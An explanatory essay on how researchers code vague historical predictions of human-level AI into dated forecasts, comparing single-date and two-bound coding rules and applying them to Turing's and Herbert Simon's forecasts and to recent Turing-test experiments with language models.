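# Turning vague historical statements about thinking machines into dated forecasts

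## What a dated forecast needs, and two rules for extracting one

A forecast of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a prediction of when a machine will have cognitive abilities comparable to a human's. Computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have made such forecasts since 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing estimated how well computers would imitate people in conversation by about 2000. Some forecasters named a year, while others wrote "within thirty years" or "during this century". Many did not specify exactly what the machine would have to do.

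To count or graph these statements, researchers first have to code them, which means reducing each one to fixed fields such as speaker, year, event and forecast date. Each coded statement makes one row of a dataset. A forecast's milestone is the event it is about. Its horizon is the number of years from when it was made to the date it names, so a speaker who in 1970 expected human-level AI in 1990 had a horizon of 20 years. Coding involves a good deal of interpretation, so two careful coders can read the same "within thirty years" and enter dates 15 years apart.

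### Why researchers code old statements

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), searched the literature back to the 1950s and gathered 257 predictions about AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, counted 95 of these as timelines for human-level AI and used them to test two pieces of folklore. One is the Maes–Garreau law, which says that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive near the end of their own lives. They calculated the gap between each forecast date and the year the speaker could expect to die, and checked whether the gaps clustered around zero. The other is the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, which they tested by counting how many years ahead each forecast placed it. Both tests require a number for every statement.

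They also wanted to compare AI researchers' forecasts with those of journalists and amateurs, since the forecasts should differ if researchers know something useful about the date. The comparison failed because they had mistaken a column on how each speaker arrived at a prediction for a column on who was an expert, as Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*.

Other suspected biases affect which statements reach a dataset. *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, a 2015 review by AI Impacts, a research project that studies AI timelines, lists two. Optimists about AI may be more likely to become AI experts, and predictions of early dates may be more likely to enter the public record. A researcher can look for the second bias by comparing public statements with survey answers from similar people, if each row records its type of source.

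Coded forecasts also let readers score the forecasters once the dates have passed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies expected progress to be slightly faster than it was, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Readers can only make such a fine adjustment when forecasts have clear dates and milestones.

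### The fields of a row

A usable row holds the speaker, the year of the statement, the exact words, the source, the milestone, the date or range, the probability and any condition. Getting the first four right is mostly a matter of care. Knowing the speaker and the year lets a coder spot a person who has repeated an old forecast, and separate a forecast from what the speaker came to believe later. For example, the data that Stuart Armstrong released in August 2012 include his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207. He disclosed this at the time and said he no longer stood by the prediction. The row is still correct because it records what he said in 2007.

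Recording a statement's exact words lets other people redo the coding. Armstrong released his data both with and without his date estimates, and encouraged readers to make their own estimates using the version without his. He asked them to set their criteria in advance and to report their results whether or not they matched his.

The milestone is harder to identify. When Alexander Kruel interviewed AI researchers about machines "roughly as good as humans", Pei Wang took the phrase to mean a machine that processes information on roughly human principles, even if its behavior and capabilities differ from a person's. Nils Nilsson answered a different question, about when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. Nobody knows whether these two events would happen at around the same time. AI Impacts points out that both men had room to explain themselves, and that in a short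 survey at least one of them would have been misunderstood.

Survey results show how much a forecast's date can depend on this field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. For the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, the median was 2116, 69 years later. Even when the definition stayed the same, different framings of the question moved the estimates by 10 to 15 years. A coder who files both kinds of forecast under "human-level AI" will record a disagreement between speakers who may only be forecasting different events.

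Probability needs its own field because people use "predict" for different degrees of belief. One speaker may name the year by which AI seems more likely than not, and another the year by which it seems almost certain. Even if they have the same expectations about AI, the second speaker's date will be later, perhaps by decades.

The last field records any conditions on the forecast. Armstrong and Sotala count "if A, then B will happen" as a valid prediction, but it cannot be coded like an unconditional one. Suppose someone says that machines will match humans by 2020 if governments keep up their funding. If the funding stops in 2005 and no such machine exists by 2020, the forecast has not failed, but it would look like a miss if the row left out the condition.

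### A forecast that needs little coding, and one that needs a lot

On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028, as the site Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. About a year earlier, he had defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most humans typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Full AGI, which would include feats such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. Under the test Legg proposed, the system has to pass a broad suite of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings have to search for months without finding a weak point.

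The row needs a definition because people who look at the same AI system already disagree about whether AGI exists. *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), published in September by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports remarks that Legg made to the *Financial Times*. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, announced the AGI era, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. Legg rejected both claims and doubted that the model met even OpenAI's own definition, which concerns most economically valuable cognitive work. A row with only "AGI" in the milestone field could therefore count as fulfilled or unfulfilled, depending on who checked it.

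Compare Legg's forecast with an invented one from the year 2000, "machines will think within a generation".

| Field | Legg, November 2026 | "Machines will think within a generation", 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Minimal AGI, with a definition and a proposed test | "Think", undefined |
| Date or range | Before 2028 | Anything from 2010 to 2030, depending on the coder |
| Probability | 65%, provisional | None given |
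| Condition | None given | None given |

The spread in the date field comes from two separate choices. The first is the length of a generation, which might be 20, 25 or 30 years and so end in 2020, 2025 or 2030. The second is whether the speaker meant the end of that span or some time during it. A coder who assumes the latter may enter the midpoint, which gives 2010, 2012 (rounded down) or 2015. One sentence can therefore be given six defensible dates, none of which the speaker stated.

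Legg's forecast has a similar problem, but the doubt is about one year instead of twenty. In September he was still giving 50% "by 2028", and in November the phrase was "before 2028". Some people include 2028 in "by 2028" and others do not, so a coder has to decide whether the deadline moved by a year.

Most old forecasts are closer to the invented sentence. Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts on any subject tend to be when they are made at least ten years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that it was hard to learn much from the historical record, partly because so many of the forecasts were too imprecise to judge. One exception, from 1972, put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, which can be checked against measurements. A vaguer forecast, from 1964, was that automation would advance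 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. If chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but on a broader reading it failed.

He also found that forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence, and that words such as "possibly" and "likely" cover a huge range of probabilities. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time has a good record if they gave each one a 50% chance, but a poor record if they gave each 90%.

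Muehlhauser notes that a vague forecast can still be judged when every reasonable reading leads to the same verdict. Someone who said in 1950 that human-level AI would arrive within a generation was wrong whether a generation lasts 20 years or 30. But the coder cannot recover the size of the error, which any study of horizons needs.

### The single-date rule

Armstrong and Sotala wanted every timeline on one graph, so they needed one year per statement. Very few speakers had supplied it in the ideal form, a 50% chance of human-level AI by a given year. Armstrong went through the list and assigned each statement a "median" date, by this procedure:

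- If the speaker gave a range, take its midpoint, rounded down.
- If the speaker gave a year with a 50% likelihood, take that year.
- If the source collects the opinions of several experts, take the prediction of the median expert.
- If the speaker gave a date for some other grade of AI, below or above human level, and no other estimate, take that date without correcting it.
- Never choose a date that the speaker did not give, unless it is the midpoint of a range.

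The last item is the main safeguard because it stops the coder from changing a date to the one the speaker "must have" meant. It does not cover phrases such as "within a generation", which give no date until the coder assigns them a number of years.

The item on other grades of AI is riskier. Armstrong defended it by saying that the list had few forecasts for subhuman or superhuman AI, and roughly equal numbers of each, so there was little reason to correct in one direction. That is reasonable for an average over the whole list, but it doesn't help with an individual row. It could also mislead in a comparison between groups if one group talked mostly about superintelligence and the other about partial AI.

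Treating a survey as one median expert also discards information about how the experts' answers varied. In the comments on Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), his first analysis of the data, a reader pointed out that some surveys reported how many experts had chosen each date, and wondered whether valuable information was being wasted. Armstrong agreed that the process could be improved. He had already acknowledged "somewhat arbitrary choices and judgement calls" in the post.

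Many of those calls concerned the word "within". "Within thirty years" can mean the thirtieth year (the end-date reading) or a span that starts now, for which the coder enters the midpoint (the range reading). The procedure does not specify which reading is right. Armstrong read extracts from the original papers and decided case by case. This is sensible but hard for anyone else to reproduce, and two speakers who used identical words could end up with different dates.

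### The two-bound rule

AI Impacts (2015) recoded the same collection with a more cautious method, described in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Its coders recorded a year by which a statement implies AI is more likely than not to exist, a year by which it implies AI is less likely than not to exist, or both, rather than one central date for each speaker.

The minimum probable year, or minPY, is the earliest year in which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. Someone who expects AI before 3000 implies that it will probably exist in 3000 and every later year, so the minPY is 3000. The maximum improbable year, or maxIY, is the latest year in which a statement implies that AI is less likely than not to exist. Someone who denies that AI will exist by 2080 implies that it is improbable in 2080 and every earlier year, so the maxIY is 2080.

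A little notation shows how this relates to the single-date rule. Let *p(t)* be the probability that a speaker gives to human-level AI existing by year *t*. This can only stay level or rise as *t* gets later. Let *m* be the year in which it reaches one half, the speaker's true median. The single-date rule tries to estimate *m*. The two-bound rule only fences it in:

maxIY ≤ *m* ≤ minPY

Often a statement gives only one of the two bounds, and it may be far from *m*. AI Impacts gives the example of a person who thinks AI is more likely than not by 2020 and is asked whether there will be AI in 2060. The person says yes, so the coder records a minPY of 2060, which is accurate for the answer but 40 years later than the person's actual view. A graph of minPY dates therefore shows the latest that people could be expecting AI, and their actual medians are earlier. Similarly, a person who disagrees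 that AI will exist in 2050 gets a maxIY of 2050, though the person may think it just as unlikely in 2065.

The rule has one advantage with forecasts of superintelligence. A machine far above human level is also at least at human level, so "superintelligence by 2050" supports a minPY of 2050 whether or not errors cancel out, while "partial AI by 2050" does not support that date.

### Four statements under both rules

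Suppose that four people made the following statements about human-level AI in the year 2000.

| Statement | Single-date rule | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Within thirty years" | 2030 (end-date reading) or 2015 (range reading) | 2030 | None |
| "About 2045" | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| "Not by 2080" | Unclear; 2080 if the coder takes the only year given | None | 2080 |
| "Obviously before 3000" | 3000 (end-date reading) or 2500 (range reading) | 3000 | None |

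"About 2045" is the easy one. The speaker has pointed at a central date, and the rules agree.

Under the single-date rule, the right date for "within thirty years" depends on how sure the speaker was. If they were nearly certain of AI by 2030, their median must have been some way before it, and 2015 is a fair guess. If they meant "thirty years or so from now", their median was near 2030. The two-bound rule avoids this choice because 2030 is a safe upper limit in either case, but the resulting row would also fit a speaker who expected AI in 2005. AI Impacts makes a related complaint about midpoints. People who say AI will come "in about 100 years" and people who say "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but treating the second phrase as a range and taking its midpoint would put their dates 50 years apart.

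Armstrong's published criteria do not really cover "not by 2080". The speaker has ruled out a period without saying when, or whether, AI will come. Entering 2080 would treat the earliest date the speaker would consider as a best guess, while dropping the row would remove a skeptic from the data. The two-bound rule is clearly better here because it has a column for this kind of statement.

"Obviously before 3000" causes trouble under both rules. The speaker was probably scoffing at the idea that AI might take a thousand years, and may have expected it within decades. The single-date rule gives 3000 or 2500, and either figure would make an average much later. The minPY of 3000 is accurate as a bound, but AI Impacts warns that a reader can easily forget how far it is from the earliest date at which the speaker thought AI likely. Both rules also lose the word "obviously" because they use a threshold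 of one half, so near-certainty and a slight lean produce the same row unless the probability field distinguishes them. Legg's revision in 2026 would nearly disappear in the same way, because the single-date rule gives 2028 at both 50% and 65% if the coder treats "by 2028" and "before 2028" as the same deadline.

On the real collection the rules gave fairly similar medians, 2030 for the single dates, 2037 for minPY and 2033 for maxIY. But the minPY and maxIY medians come from partly different sets of people, so they can't be read as bounds on the typical forecaster's belief. In the table, three statements have a minPY, with a median of 2045, and two have a maxIY, with a median of 2062 (rounded down). The median upper bound (minPY) is therefore 17 years earlier than the median lower bound (maxIY), although no individual speaker contradicted themselves.

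## Turing in 1950: which event was forecast

Turing's 1950 forecast is more precise than most later ones. He gave a date, a time limit, a percentage and a storage capacity for the computer. Coders can still misread the forecast, because the percentage looks like the probability of the event and the event falls well short of human-level AI.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. People now call this the Turing test and usually play it with a machine and a person of either sex.

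Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He defined storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, so 10⁹ means a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. That is about 6,000 times the capacity he gave for the computer then working at Manchester. At least one online copy of the paper misprints 10⁹ as "109", which would make the machine far smaller than Manchester's.

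The same passage contains a second forecast, about how people use words. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This could come true if people got used to the phrase, even if no machine played the game well. Checking it would take something like an opinion poll, although Turing had called it absurd to settle the question with a Gallup poll. This forecast needs its own row, and a summary such as "Turing expected thinking machines by 2000" combines it with the first.

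### The date and the 70%

The date is easy to determine. Fifty years from 1950 is 2000, and "the end of the century" in the second forecast suggests that Turing had the same time in mind for both. "About" allows a few years either way. There is little reason to use the range reading here, which would give 1975, because Turing did not write "within fifty years".

The 70% measures the interrogator's accuracy. An interrogator who guesses at random is right half the time, and one the machine never fools is right every time. A machine that holds interrogators to 70% has therefore gone three-fifths of the way from never fooling anyone to being indistinguishable from a person. The figure doesn't measure how sure Turing was that such machines would exist. He wrote only "I believe" about that, and went on to defend publishing conjectures, so the probability field should be empty.

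Recording either percentage as Turing's probability misrepresents his forecast. Suppose a coder enters "a 30% chance that a machine passes the Turing test by 2000". Under the two-bound rule, an event with a 30% chance is less likely than not, so 2000 becomes a maxIY with no minPY, and Turing looks like a skeptic. If the coder takes 70% as Turing's confidence, 2000 becomes a minPY with no maxIY, and his median moves to some earlier year. Either error also distorts his Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), with lower scores being better. If no machine had passed by 2000, Turing would score 0.09 on the first misreading and 0.49 on the second, though he stated neither probability.

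Armstrong and Sotala open their paper with Turing's "estimation of a 30% pass rate on Turing test by the year 2000". The arithmetic is correct, since an interrogator who is right 70% of the time is wrong 30% of the time. But the phrase omits the five minutes, the average interrogator and the size of the computer, and a reader who has not seen the original could take 30% for the chance that a machine passes. On the next page they shorten the forecast to "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000", with no percentage. *Understanding Is a Process*, a paper on how to assess understanding in machines, gives nearly the same short version.

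Turing did not forecast that a machine would pass his test. To pass, the machine had to make the interrogator decide wrongly as often as in the game between a man and a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing's paper, treats the man–woman game as part of the scoring. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular people, points out that the 70% figure belongs to a separate prediction, that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. A machine that fooled interrogators in 30% of games would fulfil that prediction. It would pass the test if men also fooled them in 30% of games, but fail if men did so in 45%.

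### "At least 100 years"

In January 1952 the BBC broadcast a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. No recording survives, but the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes the script in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Newman raised the idea of a contest with "no questions barred", and Turing thought it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance. The speakers read from the script, and Turing had changed his part more than the others had changed theirs, so his estimate was probably not offhand.

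Proudfoot uses the remark to reject as a myth the idea that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the start of this century. It is less clear whether Turing had changed his mind since 1950. A BBC producer who met him that year suspected that a poor reception for the paper had made him "excessively cautious". Turing could also have held both views, because five minutes with an average interrogator is a much easier test than a long examination.

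The two statements are still hard to fit together. The 1950 game already allowed questions on almost any subject, so "no questions barred" does not obviously describe a harder game, and a machine that wins 30% of its games surely stands some chance. The best way to reconcile them is to suppose that the later contest had no short time limit and a higher standard. The test discussed in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952) gives this some support, since the machine had to fool a considerable proportion of a jury, although "considerable" could mean 30%.

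With each statement coded for its own milestone, Turing has three rows.

| Milestone | Year of statement | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogators right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | 1950 | 2000 | 2000 |
| Educated people speak freely of machines thinking | 1950 | 2000 | None |
| A machine stands a chance with no questions barred | 1952 | None | 2052 |

A coder who needs one row for human-level AI has to choose between Turing's first and third statements. The first gives 2000 under the single-date rule, which accepts a date for a lesser grade of AI without correcting it. The third gives 2052, if the coder uses the only year available. Choosing the third instead of the first moves Turing's date 52 years later and doubles his horizon from 50 years to 100.

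The two-bound rule works better here. A machine with human-level abilities should be able to play a five-minute game at least as well as Turing described, so human-level AI cannot be more likely by a given year than success at the game. If success at the game was at most 50% likely before about 2000, human-level AI was too. The 1950 forecast therefore supports a maxIY of 2000 for human-level AI but no minPY. The 1952 remark raises the maxIY to 2052, provided the coder counts an unrestricted contest as no harder than human-level AI. On this reading, the two statements do not conflict, and neither gives a year by which Turing thought human-level AI was likely.

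Turing allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine could fail the imitation game, so failing would not show that a machine cannot think.

### When the forecast came true

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a computer program had passed the Turing test at an event it had organized. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled 33% of the judges in five-minute conversations. This met the standard of the 1950 forecast 14 years late. Proudfoot denies that the program passed the Turing test, and by Turing's criterion we can't tell whether 33% is a pass without measuring how often a man posing as a woman would have fooled the same judges. The disguise was fair, since Turing said in the broadcast that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem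 human.

Language models have since gone well beyond 30%. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online test in which the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games. Real people passed in only 66%, so the interrogators were often wrong about humans too. But each interrogator talked to only one partner, while Turing's can compare the machine with a person. In earlier three-party tests, which are harder for the machine, interrogators caught older language models more than 90% of the time.

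Jones and Bergen (2026) restored the comparison in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, after releasing their first results in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Interrogators chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. Some models received only background information and a brief instruction to seem human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

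Across 1,023 games, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with the same persona 56% of the time. The table converts these results into Turing's measure, the share of games in which the interrogator was right.

| System | Undergraduates right | Prolific workers right | Meets Turing's 70% with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 31% | 24% | Both groups |
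| LLaMa, persona | 55% | 35% | Both groups |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 72% | 58% | Prolific workers only |
| LLaMa, no persona | 74% | 53% | Prolific workers only |
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% | Neither group |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 83% | 75% | Neither group |

The row includes "average interrogator" because the result for the models without a persona depends on who that is. They fulfill the forecast if the average interrogator resembles a Prolific worker, and narrowly miss if the students are more typical. The time limit also matters. *Who are you?* describes a test in which over 1.5 million players identified bots correctly in 60% of games, but those chats lasted only two minutes.

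ELIZA, a rules-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 20 of its 73 games with the Prolific workers, two short of Turing's mark. Turing wrote that it would be "possible" to program such a machine by 2000, which is a weaker claim than saying somebody would have done it. Since a 1960s program came so close, a better one of the same kind might have succeeded in 2000. That is only a guess, because ELIZA may do better today than it would have then, now that people expect a machine to sound like a modern chatbot.

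Whether the forecast came true also depends on how Turing meant his storage figure. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so even at one bit each it would need 405 times the storage he specified. If he meant the figure as a limit, LLaMa's wins do not fulfill the forecast, but they do if he was only estimating how much storage would be enough, in which case he underestimated. The second reading seems more natural, since he was interested in whether a machine could play the game at all.

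None of these results can show whether a forecast recorded as "human-level AI, 2000" came true. The most common strategy among Jones and Bergen's interrogators was small talk, and in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen argues that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Removing the persona left GPT-4.5's knowledge unchanged but cut its win rate by about half.

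Two longer tests are relevant to the 1952 remark. Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 205 new Prolific workers and 15 minutes per game. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%, according to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit and let participants ask whatever they liked, in Finnish. They had predicted that judges would spot ChatGPT 5.2 more often than chance. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With so few games, the true share of right answers could be anywhere from about 30% to 65%, which is still below 70%.

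Whether this amounts to "no questions barred" in Newman's sense is debatable. The judges were free to ask anything, but they were not experts at unmasking machines. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, which few people thought to do. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model could use the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear. A panel of skilled questioners might still identify today's models.

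But Turing's remark was about when a machine would stand any chance, and the Finnish games are probably enough to meet that standard. If so, his hundred-year forecast was too long by at least 26 years. His fifty-year forecast was too short by 14 years if Eugene Goostman counts, or by 25 if the first success came in Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests. Someone studying forecasters' errors would therefore classify Turing as too pessimistic or too optimistic depending on which forecast they used.

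## Simon from 1957 to 1965: what a famous sentence meant in context

Later writers changed the meaning of Turing's forecast by shortening it, and they have done much the same to a forecast by Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who helped found AI research and won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics. They usually quote only his sentence about machines doing any work that a man can do, leaving out the paragraph around it, and they often give the wrong year. Simon had already made several more specific forecasts in 1957.

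### Four forecasts with a date and one without

On November 14, 1957, Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. He had prepared the content with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). According to the long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon predicted that within ten years:

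- a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem in mathematics;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

He then claimed more broadly that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

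The mathematician Richard Bellman thought the predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", according to Simon and Newell's published reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1958). In a magazine interview, Stewart's *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), Simon still maintained that every forecast except the one about chess had come true within the ten years, though he allowed a possible quibble over the word "most" in the forecast about theories in psychology.

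He reached that score by relaxing the milestones. For music, he cited several professional musicians who had found computer compositions aesthetically interesting when he played them recordings without identifying the music. His forecast had been that critics would find "considerable aesthetic value" in a computer's music. The looser standard was almost met when he made the forecast, since he told the 1957 audience that a competent judge already found one computer's music aesthetically interesting. He also remembered predicting a "significant" theorem and left out the word "new". Without that word the milestone is much easier, because the Logic Theorist, a program he had written with Newell and Cliff Shaw, was already proving known theorems.

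On chess, Simon admitted he was wrong "by a factor of four", since he now expected the wait to be 40 years instead of ten. Deep Blue won in 1997, almost 40 years after the talk. Simon's excuse was that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. But the only condition in the 1957 forecast concerns the rules of competition, so a coder should not add another afterwards.

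The number of rows for the talk depends on the dataset's purpose. A dataset of all AI milestones should have four, each with a minPY of 1967. AGIRecord, an online tracker of AI predictions, counts from publication and gives the chess forecast a date of 1968. The speaker field should name both Simon and Newell, because giving each man his own rows would count the four forecasts twice.

A dataset of human-level AI forecasts should probably include none of Simon's forecasts from 1957. The "coextensive" claim comes closest to that milestone, but it has no date. Simon attached the ten years to the numbered list, not to this claim, so a coder who enters 1967 has invented the date. The claim is also about the range of problems machines can handle, not how well they handle them. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of early AI forecasts, thinks it sounds as though Simon expected highly general AI within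 a few decades, especially alongside the ten-year forecasts, and Simon may well have believed that.

"Machines that think" would make an even worse milestone here. Simon believed that they already existed, so his horizon would be zero.

### Whether chess can stand in for human-level AI

A coder might still use the chess forecast as a substitute. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recalled that the first AI researchers saw great chess playing as the core of human intellectual behavior. If Simon shared that view, his date for a chess champion was also a rough date for much more. The single-date rule might even allow the substitution, because it accepts a date for a lesser grade of AI without correcting it. But Armstrong and Sotala define a timeline prediction as a date for the creation of AI, and a chess program alone hardly qualifies.

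The two milestones are better kept separate, because "a computer will be chess champion by 1967" can be right even when "whatever can win at chess can do everything else" is wrong. Deep Blue played better chess than any human but had no general intelligence. According to the *ICGA Simon obituary* (2001), Simon was disappointed by how it won. He had hoped for a program that used rules of thumb to pick out a few promising moves, as people do, but Deep Blue relied mainly on brute force. While writing a paper on the Turing test, the philosopher William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask about the chess forecast. Simon replied that the four predictions had nothing to do with that test (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998).

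The two-bound rule does not justify the substitution either. Turing's five-minute game gave a bound on human-level AI because any machine with human-level abilities should be able to play it. But almost every human would lose to the world chess champion, so a machine could match people in general and still not win the title. A date for one event therefore does not bound the date of the other.

AGIRecord, for example, mixes them. It files the chess forecast under "AGI", then explains the miss by noting that no computer took the world chess title until 1997. Anyone who calculates the error from that explanation gets 29 years, which is right for chess but would imply that AGI arrived with Deep Blue.

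### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon wrote that machines "will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a ..." Muehlhauser, who quotes the whole passage, doubts that this is a forecast of human-level AI with a clear time limit, although it looks like one when read alone.

The passage is about which jobs people would hold in twenty years. Simon's answer relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that work should go to whoever is relatively best at it, even if someone else is better at everything. He expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that require moving around and handling things in rough, irregular surroundings. His examples were some manual work, operating machinery such as earth-moving equipment, some problem solving that follows no set program, and services that depend on meeting people face to face. He also expected people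 to do somewhat less of an organization's daily work and spend more time maintaining the system that did it.

Muehlhauser argues that if Simon thought people would keep an advantage over machines in so many areas, it is unclear whether he meant human-level AI. The argument has some force because one of those areas is solving unfamiliar problems, a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. "Capable" is also a weak word, since a machine that does a job slowly and badly is still capable of doing it. Simon might have expected people to remain better at the jobs they kept.

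But people can have a comparative advantage over machines without being better at anything. Simon explained this in another essay from 1960, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which Langlois (2002) examines in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Suppose that computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic, but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. An hour of computer time then saves a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred hours of dictation. While computer time is scarce, a firm will use it for arithmetic and hire more stenographers, even though the computer is faster at both tasks. In a similar example about executives, Simon specified that the decisions were of equal quality, so he was not assuming that machines would do the work badly.

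The wording of the famous passage fits this explanation. Simon begins the sentence about machines with "Technologically" and the next one, about the jobs people will keep, with "Economically". He is separating what machines could do from what employers would pay to have them do. He makes the same distinction in the companion essay, where he is even blunter about the technology. He wrote that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He added that this claim did not cover how people would use the machines.

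Early readers understood him this way too. Gray (1970), reviewing one of Simon's books for a student newspaper, took him to believe that computers would be able to do anything a man can do while the economy went on much as before. A letter in The New York Review of Books repeated Simon's description of himself as a technological radical but an economic conservative.

The plain reading is therefore the stronger one, and the jobs that Simon left to people are not a reason to exclude the sentence. His milestone still differs from human-level AI. "Any work" includes digging and driving, so it requires physical as well as cognitive ability. But "machines" is plural, and many specialized machines might together cover every job without any one of them being as mentally flexible as a person. If a coder accepts that doing all human work would require human-level cognition somewhere in the system,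 the sentence supports a minPY for human-level AI.

The milestone field should therefore read something like "machines technically able to do any human work", not "machines do all human work". In the 2023 survey, AI researchers still gave very different dates for the two. The distinction also affects how to check the forecast. People still had plenty of jobs in 1980, as Simon had predicted, but this isn't evidence that he was right or wrong about the technology. People would have kept jobs if machines could do very little, or if machines could do everything but were more profitable to use elsewhere. Langlois finds that the economic predictions in the companion essay hold up remarkably well, including the shift of workers into services. The technical forecast failed, because nobody in 1980 or 1985 could have built machines able to do all the work a person can do.

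### A 1960 text in a 1965 book

Writers disagree about when Simon made the forecast. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) says he wrote the sentence in 1965, and AGIRecord lists it as a 1965 prediction for 1985. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, so its twenty years would end in 1980.

The sentence comes from *The New Science of Management Decision* (Simon, 1960), a 50-page book in a series of published lectures, so its twenty years should be counted from 1960. People usually count from 1965 because they cite Simon's later, 111-page book, *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965). According to *expert systems and artificial intelligence in decision support systems*, a later book that looks back on it, the 1965 book has three parts. One has the title of the 1960 lectures, and another has almost the same title as the companion essay.

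A reprint can be a new forecast if the speaker has reconsidered the date and still stands by it. There is some evidence that Simon did, because he defended the book against a review by the economist Robert Heilbroner in a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books. But they disagreed about whether automation would cause unemployment, not about when machines would be able to do everything. The unchanged "twenty years" also suggests a simple reprint. If Simon still expected the machines by 1980, he should have written "fifteen years" in 1965, and if he now expected them by 1985, he had postponed his forecast by five years without saying so.

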